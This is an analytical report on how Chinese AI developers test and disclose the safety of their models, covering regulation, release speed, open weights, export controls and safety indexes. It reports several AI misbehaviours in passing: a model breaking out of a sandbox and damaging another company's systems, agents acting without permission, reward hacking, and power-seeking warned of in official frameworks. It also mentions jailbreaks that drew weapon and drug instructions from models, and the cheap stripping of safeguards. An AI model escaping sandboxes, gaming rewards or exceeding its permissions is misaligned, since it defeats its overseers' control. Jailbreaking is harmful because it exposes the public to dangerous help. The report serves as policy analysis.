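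Colville adds a commercial motive. According to an official expert commentary, the 2025 framework would help win international trust and so make it easier for Chinese AI to expand abroad. Colville also got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl, using a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. The two companies had evidently put less work into this problem than into political content, though this doesn't show what officials believe.

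The technical documents are hard to reconcile with the suspicious reading. The 2024 framework says that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. Nobody would need to claim this to justify censoring a chatbot. The 2025 edition adds that the AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before it starts to seek power, and a later commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Wang's warning about sandboxes closely matches what OpenAI's models had done in July. On 17 September, even Chen's ministry released details of AI "hijacking" websites and secretly building an "underground forum", China News Service reported.

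Paul Triolo attended the same conference as Graylin and came away more hopeful. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and a leading AI safety researcher there joked that they "could have been written by me". Triolo's and Graylin's accounts differ partly because they describe different groups. Triolo spent much of his time with evaluators and governance institutes, whose thinking had changed a lot in a year, while Graylin was describing regulators and the companies that build the models, who had changed much less.

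Concern about AI systems themselves therefore seems genuine, at least among the people who write the frameworks, and Xi has mentioned it in speeches. The sceptics are right that it ranks low, since there is still no pass mark for loss of control. That could change quickly if Xi made it a priority, so developers have some reason to learn how to run these tests before they are required, though the reason is weak for a start-up that has to launch next month.

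### When officials' careers depended on safety

Nobody has measured whether political pressure makes Chinese AI developers test more. The closest causal evidence comes from the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang, who studied a programme to reduce workplace deaths. Fisman described the findings in *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an interview with the American Economic Association.

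In the early 2000s a Chinese worker was well over ten times as likely to die on the job as an American or British one. Leaders promoted local officials largely for economic growth, and public anger over mine collapses and fires was rising. In 2004 the government set a national target for cutting workplace deaths, by about 10 percent a year in Fisman's example, and divided it among the provinces, giving each a "death ceiling". An official whose province exceeded its ceiling could expect to lose a promotion.

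Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012, or roughly 8 percent a year, about what the ceilings required. To see whether the reports were honest, Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, so a result above 1 meant the province had missed its target. Many results were exactly 1 or just below, and far fewer were just above 1.

Better safety can't produce that pattern by itself. Suppose a province can expect 1,300 deaths in a year and has a ceiling of 1,300. If the deaths were independent of one another, chance alone would typically move the total by about

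√1,300 ≈ 36

in either direction. The real variation would be larger, because one mine collapse can kill dozens of people. An official can make 1,300 deaths more likely than 1,500 by inspecting mines, but no inspection can reliably produce 1,300 instead of 1,301. Honest figures would therefore have put many provinces slightly over their ceilings.

The timing also pointed to manipulation. The figures showed no such break through the third quarter of each year, so officials seem to have adjusted them towards the end, when they could see how close they were. Fisman thought they had found some way to "fudge the numbers" other than hiding bodies, and compared it with reports that Chicago police had reclassified homicides as natural deaths.

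The cluster shows that officials manipulated figures near the ceiling, but not how much of the 45 percent fall was real. Every province had a ceiling, so there was no comparison group, and deaths might have fallen anyway as China grew richer.

An earlier study, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015), gives some reason to think that career incentives also changed what happened inside companies. It found that workers at politically connected Chinese firms died at two to three times the rate of workers at other firms, but the gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion. Connected firms may differ from others in ways the comparison missed. Still, the result fits the idea that regulators are lenient with well-connected companies unless their own careers are at risk, and China's favoured AI developers are very well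 connected.

The lesson for AI depends on the kind of harm, and it applies fairly well to content safety. Officials already suffer when a chatbot causes a political scandal, and the national standard gives companies a numerical target. Fisman warned that if people can manipulate something as concrete as a death count, one should worry more about measures that are easier to manipulate. A company's self-assessment is much easier to manipulate because the company writes the questions.

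The CAC could look for the same kind of cluster in the scores companies report. Many results of 91 percent and almost none of 89 would look suspicious, but they wouldn't prove cheating, since an honest company also keeps adjusting its model until it passes and then stops. Officials would learn more by testing the models themselves and comparing the results with the companies' scores.

The comparison is much weaker for frontier risk. Workplace deaths occur every year, so neglect of safety soon shows up in a province's figures. A province might go ten years without a catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not its developers tested anything. If Beijing set a ceiling of zero such disasters, even local leaders who did nothing would meet it at first. To influence developers before a disaster, the leadership would have to reward officials for something observable earlier, such as whether independent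 testers had examined each new model for dangerous abilities. Even then, experience with the death ceilings suggests that some officials would soon count very superficial tests as sufficient.

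## Why would a developer skip or shorten the review?

Even a superficial test takes time, and Chinese start-ups are in a hurry. A company can hardly skip the content tests for a public chatbot in China, because officials try out the model before it launches. It is much freer to skip tests for frontier risk, which the filing does not require, and to decide when to publish a model's weights.

### The race to release

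In late 2025 the American AI researcher Nathan Lambert asked Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, how long the company waits between finishing a model and releasing it. "Get it out fast," Li replied. "We open source it within a few hours." In the interview, ChinaTalk's *The Z.ai Playbook*, Li said that Z.ai does some evaluation after training but doesn't send the model to outside evaluators first. Li would have liked a week for business partners to try each new model, but sometimes had only two or three hours to warn them.

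The official filing takes two to five months, so Z.ai can't have been waiting for it. Publishing weights doesn't in itself require a filing, and developers rarely file again when they put a new version into an existing chatbot.

Li attributed the hurry mostly to a desire for fame. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, then saw how famous DeepSeek became by publishing the weights of R1. Among models of similar quality, Li said, only the best-known one gets attention. Publishing weights also opens the American market, where many businesses won't send data to a Chinese company's servers but will run a Chinese model on their own machines or through an American host.

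Z.ai's later releases suggest that a short delay harms a developer less than this account implies. In June 2026, paying subscribers got its GLM-5.2 model three days before the weights became public, according to Willison (2026). In August, the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, the company tested and strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

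Z.ai doesn't seem to have lost its lead by waiting. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a report with the House's select committee on China, notes that the US standards institute NIST identified the company's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date. Competition is therefore a weak excuse for refusing a two-week test, though it is a better one when the test takes four months, since a rival could easily release its next model in that time.

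Government policy can add to the hurry. The export controls that the Commerce Ministry proposed in October 2026 would cover models with at least 2 trillion parameters, among others, but not technology that is already public. This gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk notes in its analysis of the draft. The temporary registration requirement is unlikely to slow them much. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

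### The follower's argument

Some Chinese start-ups apparently reason that American companies have already released models as capable as theirs and nothing terrible happened, so another such model adds little risk. Nathan Labenz of Cognitive Revolution gathered this from his conversations in China. He compares this reasoning to Meta's when it released Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were roughly a year behind the best American systems. He thinks Meta has been right so far.

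Labenz doesn't name the people he spoke to, but Zixuan Li made a similar argument on the record about emotional dependence on chatbots. Li said that few people at Z.ai were working on the problem because its models weren't yet as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, and that Z.ai would move on to it after catching up. Li added that safety work on one model could be out of date by the next.

This argument is a poor one when the risk is emotional dependence, because people also form attachments to weaker models, as users did with the companion services that closed in 2026. Z.ai had also just trained GLM-4.6 to role-play better, which included showing more emotion. Role-playing is the ability most likely to cause attachment, and Z.ai was improving it before doing the work on the consequences.

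For disasters such as a major cyberattack, the argument depends on how long the American models have been in use. Suppose models of a given ability cause disasters at random, at an average rate of *r* per month. The chance of seeing none in *n* months is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. A quiet period of *n* months therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about

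*r* = 3/*n* per month.

A year without a disaster rules out only rates above one every four months, and three months without one rule out only rates above one a month. Neither is very reassuring when even one disaster in ten years would be unacceptable, but Meta at least had a year of other people's experience to draw on.

Being behind is a weaker argument for skipping or shortening review now that Chinese developers trail by less. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a September 2026 estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the best systems. The article predicts that the gap will grow to perhaps nine months, partly because American companies have made it harder to copy their models' abilities by training on the models' outputs. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, also finds that evaluations consistently put Chinese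 models behind over the past year. A wider gap would make the argument somewhat stronger again.

The argument also works only if the American model was available to everyone, which is no longer always true. Anthropic let only selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model, for defensive security work. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Z.ai could take no reassurance from Mythos's record, because nobody had seen what criminals would do with that model.

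A developer can no longer point to an absence of incident reports. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The House committees also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These attacks were not catastrophes.

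Even if a Chinese model is only as capable as an American one, publishing its weights creates a different risk. An American company that finds criminals using its closed service can block their accounts, add filters or withdraw the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once it published the weights.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, made a more careful version of the argument in a 2024 speech, proposing a "45-degree line" on which safety and capability rise together. Labenz infers that building very strong safeguards against abilities that don't exist yet may be wasted effort. That seems reasonable for safeguards, but it doesn't justify skipping tests, because a developer needs them to find out which abilities its model has.

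### Rules for services, not models

Chinese law gives developers another reason to test less. Its main AI rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer's duties depend on what it does with a model after training.

A company doesn't have to file anything if its researchers only use the model internally, and neither does a university that trains a model for its own experiments.

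A company that uploads model weights for anyone to download isn't running a service, so the upload alone doesn't require a filing. Most developers also run a chatbot in China, which does require one. Officials then test the chatbot for content, but the company doesn't need their approval to publish the weights, which may already have spread around the world.

The rules are less clear for a developer that sells its model to businesses. Bit Wise found much higher hurdles for public products than for business products, and suggested that this might lead some companies to concentrate on business customers. But regulators have apparently applied the filing to some business products. A bank that runs downloaded weights on its own computers for its own staff is even further from offering a public service. Li described a trade in such installations, in which other companies set up DeepSeek's models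 for clients without DeepSeek's involvement.

If a developer launches abroad, the Interim Measures don't apply to the foreign service. Bit Wise suggested that companies might open overseas first while they waited for a filing at home. Z.ai trains its models in China but serves foreign customers from Singapore, on a separate platform.

Anyone who builds a public service in China on a model's published weights becomes the service's provider and takes on the provider's duties. A business that trains the model further will probably have to go through the full filing. It must also label AI-generated content and, if it offers an AI companion, follow the companion rules. So far, criminal liability has also fallen on the provider. In the AlienChat case, the court punished the two people who built the app, while the foreign developer of the underlying model was not a defendant.

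The builder of such a service may not be able to carry out every check in the national standard. Published weights usually come without the training data, so a business that downloads them can sample only the data it adds itself. The standard also no longer requires builders to start from a model that has completed the filing. Because the standard covers content, neither the original developer nor the business that builds on its model has to test whether the model can help make a weapon.

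### Can the state take a model back?

Labenz several times heard people in China defend this approach on the grounds that the newest models are too large for an ordinary person to run on a phone or laptop, so businesses will run them, and the state can regulate those businesses. He also found officials and researchers fairly relaxed about open weights because they believed China could remove a dangerous model at home. The authorities could pressure cloud companies, delist the model and perhaps trace an unregistered operation by its electricity use. Labenz heard these views in private conversations, and they are not published policy.

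The point about hardware is partly right. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored in a compressed format at half a byte each, they take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

Holding them in memory would take 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost $54 an hour at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour. Someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to set this up, but a criminal group planning to rob a bank could easily afford it. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model at a few thousand dollars in computing. Developers also publish smaller models. Li mentioned plans for one with 30 billion parameters, which would need about 15 gigabytes in the same format. It could run on a good home computer, though it would be much less capable.

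China can remove a model from circulation, but not completely. Regulators were still finding websites with unassessed AI services in 2026, and a copy on a private computer is harder to find than a website. Other countries have much less power to remove a model. Labenz considers this a blind spot in Chinese thinking, because a release that China could reverse at home is permanent everywhere else. He worries most about biological risk, which could come back to China. His objection is convincing because malware and pathogens spread beyond the country whose government failed to remove the model.

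The proposed export controls are the first Chinese rules to deal directly with the weights of the most advanced models, but they are lenient about publishing those weights. According to Xinhua, open releases would get automatic licences, granted practically on application. Foreigners could keep using a covered model through an app, a website or an API without an export licence, but installing it on a foreign customer's own servers would count as an export. A company could therefore face a closer check for selling one private copy to a foreign bank than for publishing the weights for anyone to download. The ministry says it wants to encourage open-source development.

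The draft is much stricter about technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would ban its export. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have since released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Tencent removed cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it in November, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship model.

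A few weeks is a short time to change a large model, but ITHome reports that the ministry consulted leading companies before it published the draft, so they may have known what was coming. Exporters must also judge for themselves whether they need to register a technology. A developer can't judge this properly without finding out what its model can do, so it has a reason to test the model even when it isn't launching a service in China.

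Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 two months earlier, so Beijing's draft was not the only influence. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold weights. Li said in 2025 that the company had kept an earlier flagship closed so that it could sell access.

### Whose job is it to set standards?

Few Chinese developers have published frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to take precautions if a model becomes dangerous. Labenz's best guess is that companies and officials both see setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping.

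A company that expects an official safety test soon may not want to design its own and later have to replace it. China's policy fits this explanation. A Reuters report in The Standard describes a system of state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies. It has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the world's first.

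But some companies have acted as if they were free to speak for themselves. Chinese signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish their own frontier safety policies, so they presumably did not think publishing them was improper then. Z.ai publicly explained why it had delayed GLM-5.3. In November 2026 Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm. There is no public record of the authorities objecting to either statement.

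Deference to the government might explain why a company doesn't publish a policy, but not why it doesn't test its models. It could check whether a model helps with pathogens and share the results only with regulators. At one large technology company, senior managers insisted to Labenz that they cared about catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. They had an AI agent that reported to them every day on the American safety debate, so they would know which tests American developers run.

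Developers can leave content standards to the government because it has already written them. But it hasn't set a pass mark for help with weapons or for loss of control, so a developer that waits for instructions on those risks may wait for years. Labenz also heard that some people in China see AI safety as a Western scheme to slow the country down, though he met nobody who said they believed it.

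### Money and staff

Testing for frontier risk takes skilled people and computing power, and start-ups are short of both. Answering a question about job losses, not safety, Li put Z.ai's core research team at 100 to 200 people and said the company lacked staff. A company that is short of staff has to take people off other work to do the testing. Larger companies can spend more, and Li noted that ByteDance can spread its resources over several teams.

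Z.ai's finances are also weak. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable" because its losses would rise as people used AI agents more. The company has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough advanced chips. The delays might give staff more time for testing, but many tests would need the same scarce chips.

Some tests add little to a developer's costs because customers want the results. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 with its score on CyberGym, a test of how well models find known security flaws, because a model that finds flaws is useful to defenders. The same score also indicates what attackers could do with the model. Far fewer customers would choose a model for its high score on a test of help with pathogens, so cost is a more serious obstacle to running that kind of test. If this reasoning is right, Chinese developers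 should know much more about their models' cyber abilities than about their biological ones.

Labenz's impression was that established companies such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent were more inclined to do safety work than start-ups. They may be more afraid of upsetting the government, have more money to spend, or have older habits of caution. A payments company, for example, has to be very careful about giving an AI system access to customers' money. He couldn't tell which reason mattered most.

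A start-up can be more careful than a large company. Z.ai, a loss-making start-up, publicly delayed releasing its model weights for safety reasons, while ByteDance failed to label AI content properly months after the labelling rules took effect. Start-ups also have more to lose as they grow. Z.ai now has public shareholders, and a disaster involving one of its models could hurt its share price within hours.

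### Do foreign customers ask for tests?

Foreign customers can change how a Chinese developer behaves. In late 2025, about half of Z.ai's overseas revenue came from the United States. Li said the company stored foreign customers' data outside China and tightened its privacy policy every month to meet their expectations.

Companies that use the models seem to care much less about frontier risk. Two House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for a November 2026 report. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, latency (how quickly a model responds) and flexibility, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had praised Alibaba's Qwen as "fast and cheap", according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026).

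*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. A company that wants help with inventory has no commercial reason to ask whether the same model could help make a pathogen, because the harm would fall on other people. It does have a reason to protect its own systems. DoorDash said it treated the models' outputs as untrusted and relied on overlapping safeguards. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean DoorDash needs less assurance from the developer.

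Low prices make customers even less demanding. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a small unit of text) as Chinese ones when customers use them through an API. In August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share may be higher because OpenRouter's data excludes models that companies run on their own machines.

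According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees' Republican chairmen recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. If Congress adopted these proposals, Chinese developers could lose important customers, but they would have no additional reason to test their models, because the bans would apply to Chinese models however thoroughly they had been tested.

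The report also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models. Uren finds this vague and points out that it is probably true of any AI system. The warning is also discouraging for a developer, because if lawmakers believe a Chinese model can pass the usual tests and still be dangerous, a company can't win them over by passing those tests.

The chairmen's complaint that people can cheaply strip the safeguards from Z.ai's model is more useful, because it describes a weakness that developers can reduce. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, recommends leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This gives an attacker fewer dangerous skills to unlock, though Li says no method removes the risk completely. Tencent and Moonshot had begun weakening their models' offensive abilities by the month the House report appeared, but Ding and Anderson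 link the change to pressure from Beijing.

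## What do developers actually do before release?

Chinese developers do most of their pre-release checks on a model out of public view. Outsiders can read only what a company publishes, such as a technical report or a model card (a short document that describes a model and sometimes gives test results). A count of published tests is therefore a minimum for the number run, because it leaves out any tests the company kept private.

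Companies certainly test more than they publish. Every filed service needed a safety self-assessment, which the company sent to officials but did not publish, so private testing for content safety must be very common. Frontier risk has no equivalent procedure, so a company that publishes nothing about biological weapons may or may not have tested for them privately.

### The SemiAnalysis count

In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis published the largest count of safety disclosures. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, it reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for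 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably came with some statement too vague to count.

SemiAnalysis recorded when each model was released, under what licence, and whether people could download its weights. It then read the model cards, launch notes and technical reports. As Arab 48 explains, a document counted only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about a topic such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. A company's general claim to have tested its model didn't count. SemiAnalysis also didn't apply a flagship model's result to the smaller versions released with it.

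This last rule has a large effect on the percentage, because developers often release a model in many versions. Suppose every model family had eight versions, and a company tested the flagship each time and always published the result. It would still score only 1/8, or 12.5 percent. If all nine companies released models in families of eight, the 857 releases would make up about 107 families, and 31 results would cover

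31 / 107 ≈ 29 percent

of them. The nine results available at launch would cover about 8 percent. The family size is an assumption, but even this generous way of counting leaves most flagships without a published result.

Leaving out research models changes the rate much less. The sample contained 741 models meant for products and 116 for research, so even if all 31 results belonged to product models, the rate would rise only to 4.2 percent. The starting date may matter more, because a total since 2021 includes years when hardly anyone expected a safety report with a new model. The rate for 2026 alone could be considerably higher.

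Counting every release is a reasonable way to measure what a user can find out. Someone who downloads a small version of Qwen can't assume that it behaves like the flagship, since shrinking or retraining a model can weaken its safeguards. But the method is a harsh measure of how hard companies work on safety. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank companies, because companies name and divide their model versions differently.

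A result published months after launch may come from a test done before it, so the count doesn't show that companies tested only nine models before release. But late results are of little use to a business choosing a model on launch day. If the model is open-weight, people will have copied it before they learn about a problem.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on how anyone counts versions. Z.ai published a cyber score for GLM-5.3, but that covers only one of the three areas.

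A report that the American developer Anthropic published with one of its models illustrates what is missing. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the report's biological tests. Anthropic asked the model virology questions and checked whether it could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders, using tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also tested versions of the model trained to help with any request, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do, and compared the results with human performance. The report gives enough detail for a reader to challenge Anthropic's conclusions.

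The SemiAnalysis report gave no comparable percentage for American developers. They have published safety reports for some major launches, but they would also fall well short of 100 percent if someone counted every version they had released. The 3.6 percent figure is therefore good evidence that Chinese developers disclose little, but it can't show how much less they disclose than developers elsewhere.

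A count based on companies' own documents can also miss tests by outside organisations. The industry ministry's academy, CAICT, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. The 2026 round includes coding models, AI smartphones and agents that automate security work, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If CAICT tests a model but the developer doesn't mention the test, the SemiAnalysis figures omit it.

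### Grades for three companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of releases in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts studied evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas. They gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. Only three of the nine companies are Chinese. For comparison, the table includes Anthropic, which had the highest score.

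| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall, winter 2025** | D | D- | D | C+ |
| **Overall, summer 2026** | D- | D- | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

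Risk assessment, the area closest to pre-release review, covers tests for dangerous abilities, access for outside testers before launch, and rewards for reporting flaws. The institute said the lowest-ranked companies offered "little to no substance to assess". An F in this area therefore mostly means that the experts had no evidence, which is also the main difficulty with the SemiAnalysis count. Chinese companies did better on current harms, where the experts could use models' results on public safety benchmarks instead of relying on what companies chose to disclose.

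The institute tried to fill the gaps with a survey. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so a company that doesn't answer gets a lower grade. Other indicators in that area, such as reporting to the G7 and signing the European Union's code of practice, suit Western companies better. Another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled, which is a policy position and weak evidence of how carefully the company tests its models.

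Still, Western bias alone can't explain the grades. The panel included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Mistral, a French company, got the lowest overall score. Reviewers also received an explanation of Chinese regulation so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American and European customs.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to 8 November of that year, gave Chinese companies some credit for obeying Chinese law. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that they praised the binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. These rules, along with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. The summer 2026 edition was more critical. It attributed the ratings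 of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to the regulatory environment, and said that deferring entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity" about the most advanced systems.

Giving companies credit for a legal duty makes sense only if they carry it out, and ByteDance, which the index doesn't grade, was slow to follow the labelling rules. But the reviewers' explanation fits the other evidence about the filing procedure, since it suggests that these companies do most where the state requires something of them.

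Measures like these can give very different impressions of the same developer. A company might have released 95 models, about the average in the SemiAnalysis sample, and published one excellent safety report, with its latest flagship. Measured by the share of releases with a report, it would score about 1 percent. In a count of companies that have ever published a report, it would rank equally with a company that published one every time. An expert panel focusing on the current flagship might well give it a respectable grade. All three results would be accurate, but only the first would show users that 94 of the models came with no published test.

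### What individual companies have disclosed

According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says in its public document on how it builds models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, and combines automatic filters with human review to deal with some problems in its data. This description is general and doesn't connect any result to a particular model.

DeepSeek's technical papers are more informative. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* points out a figure in them showing that attackers got past a DeepSeek model's safety limits up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek probably reported this honestly, since a company has little reason to invent a result that makes it look worse than its competitors. But it disclosed the result late. It released R1 in January 2025 and didn't publish its detailed safety report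 until September, with the version of the R1 paper in the journal *Nature*.

DeepSeek said a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem. That system presumably covers the company's own website and app. It would not protect a bank that ran the downloaded weights on its own computers, or stop a criminal who did the same, and R1's weights had been public since launch day.

DeepSeek's reported but unpublished tests for self-replication and cyberattack ability are harder to assess. Outsiders don't know whether the company ran them before or after launch, or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

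**Z.ai** is the most open of the three Chinese companies in the index, according to the Future of Life Institute. Reviewers credited it with some useful arrangements for responding to incidents and for reducing threats when staff use its models. Its best-documented pre-release work is the two-week delay of GLM-5.3's weights. The risk, the early access for security partners and the timing are all on public record.

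Even Z.ai doesn't fully control how much it discloses. It published a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. It later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* links this to Chinese rules on how companies and researchers may disclose such flaws. A detailed report on a model's cyber abilities would probably raise similar legal questions. Some companies may therefore publish less about cyber risk than they know, possibly for good legal reasons.

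**Alibaba** divides its safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team. The index's reviewers found Alibaba more open than its peers about misaligned behaviour, in which a model pursues something its developers didn't intend. They thought it had properly handled an incident in which AI agents acted without permission.

In June 2026 the Qwen team also published a paper on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without really doing it. The team concluded that training a model hard on an imperfect goal inevitably causes this, which is quite a frank statement from a company that sells coding agents. But customers can't learn from research on a general weakness how often a particular Qwen model cheats, and SemiAnalysis would have been right not to count the paper as a test result for any particular model.

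According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, **Moonshot** removed dangerous cyberattack material from its training data before release, yet the finished model scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark. A model can evidently learn much of what an attacker needs from ordinary programming material. Only a test of the finished model could show how little the precaution had achieved.

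Tencent probably ran at least informal tests before launching Hy4, because it would have needed some knowledge of what the model could do to decide which cyber functions to remove. There is even less evidence about ByteDance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that the company had a new safety department by October 2026, but this doesn't show which tests the department runs or whether it can delay a product.

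Colville also searched Chinese developers' technical papers for accidents. The papers describe agents that used network access their sandboxes already allowed, and some that crashed their developers' own systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or damaging another organisation's systems, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face. Chinese developers may not have had such an accident, but they must report serious cybersecurity incidents only to the authorities, so the public might not have heard about one.

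Employees could tell the public about hidden tests or accidents, but they have little protection if they do. In the summer 2026 index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Reviewers found no reported cases of retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, which could mean that staff have had nothing to complain about or that they have been afraid to complain.

### Promises and conduct

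At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to have frontier safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each policy was to explain which severe risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. Z.ai was among the first to sign.

In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise and that compliance elsewhere was uneven. Around the same time, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing a plan for existential risk. When the institute collected evidence for its summer 2026 index, two years after the Seoul summit, Z.ai still had no published policy, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek.

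In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also endorsed a set of domestic AI safety commitments, Concordia AI (2025) reported. The AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body, coordinated the pledge. The companies' promises included setting up safety teams, testing their models by attacking them, and being more open about the models. A revised version in July 2025 gave more attention to frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, did not sign this one.

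The domestic commitments are harder to check than the Seoul ones. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a promised policy, but they may not know whether it has tested its models as promised. They can judge only the openness part of the domestic pledge, and the record on that is poor. Well over a year after the first round, SemiAnalysis found very few published results, although many of the models in its sample were older than the pledge.

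Companies get some benefit just from signing. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by experts from many countries, highlighted the pledge by the 17 companies, according to China Daily. The institute's reviewers also gave some companies with no published policy higher grades for having signed commitments, although one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". If companies get recognition for signing alone, their managers have little reason to spend money on carrying out the commitments.

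Publishing a policy doesn't guarantee good conduct. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approach dangerous limits, some arguing that competitors might not do the same. Outsiders could notice this because they could compare the new policies with the earlier ones. If Z.ai or Alibaba quietly loosened an internal safety limit, nobody outside the company would know.

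The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than China's commercial companies. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, together with results from its own evaluations. This weakens the idea that Chinese institutions can't publish their own standards before the government does. But a state-backed laboratory is a special case, because it has less need to launch before competitors and officials are less likely to think it is overstepping its role.

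### Do start-ups disclose more than large companies?

Z.ai, a start-up, answered the institute's survey and publicly explained the delay of GLM-5.3, while Alibaba, which has far more money and staff, did not answer the survey. On Nathan Labenz's visit to China, however, established companies seemed more inclined than start-ups to do safety work. Both observations could be correct, because a company can test its models without publishing anything about the tests.

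Let *t* be the share of its models that a company tests for a given risk, and *d* the share of those tests that it publishes. The share of models with a published test is then *t* × *d*. Take two hypothetical companies:

| | Share tested (*t*) | Share of tests published (*d*) | Models with a published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Start-up | 20% | 50% | 10% |

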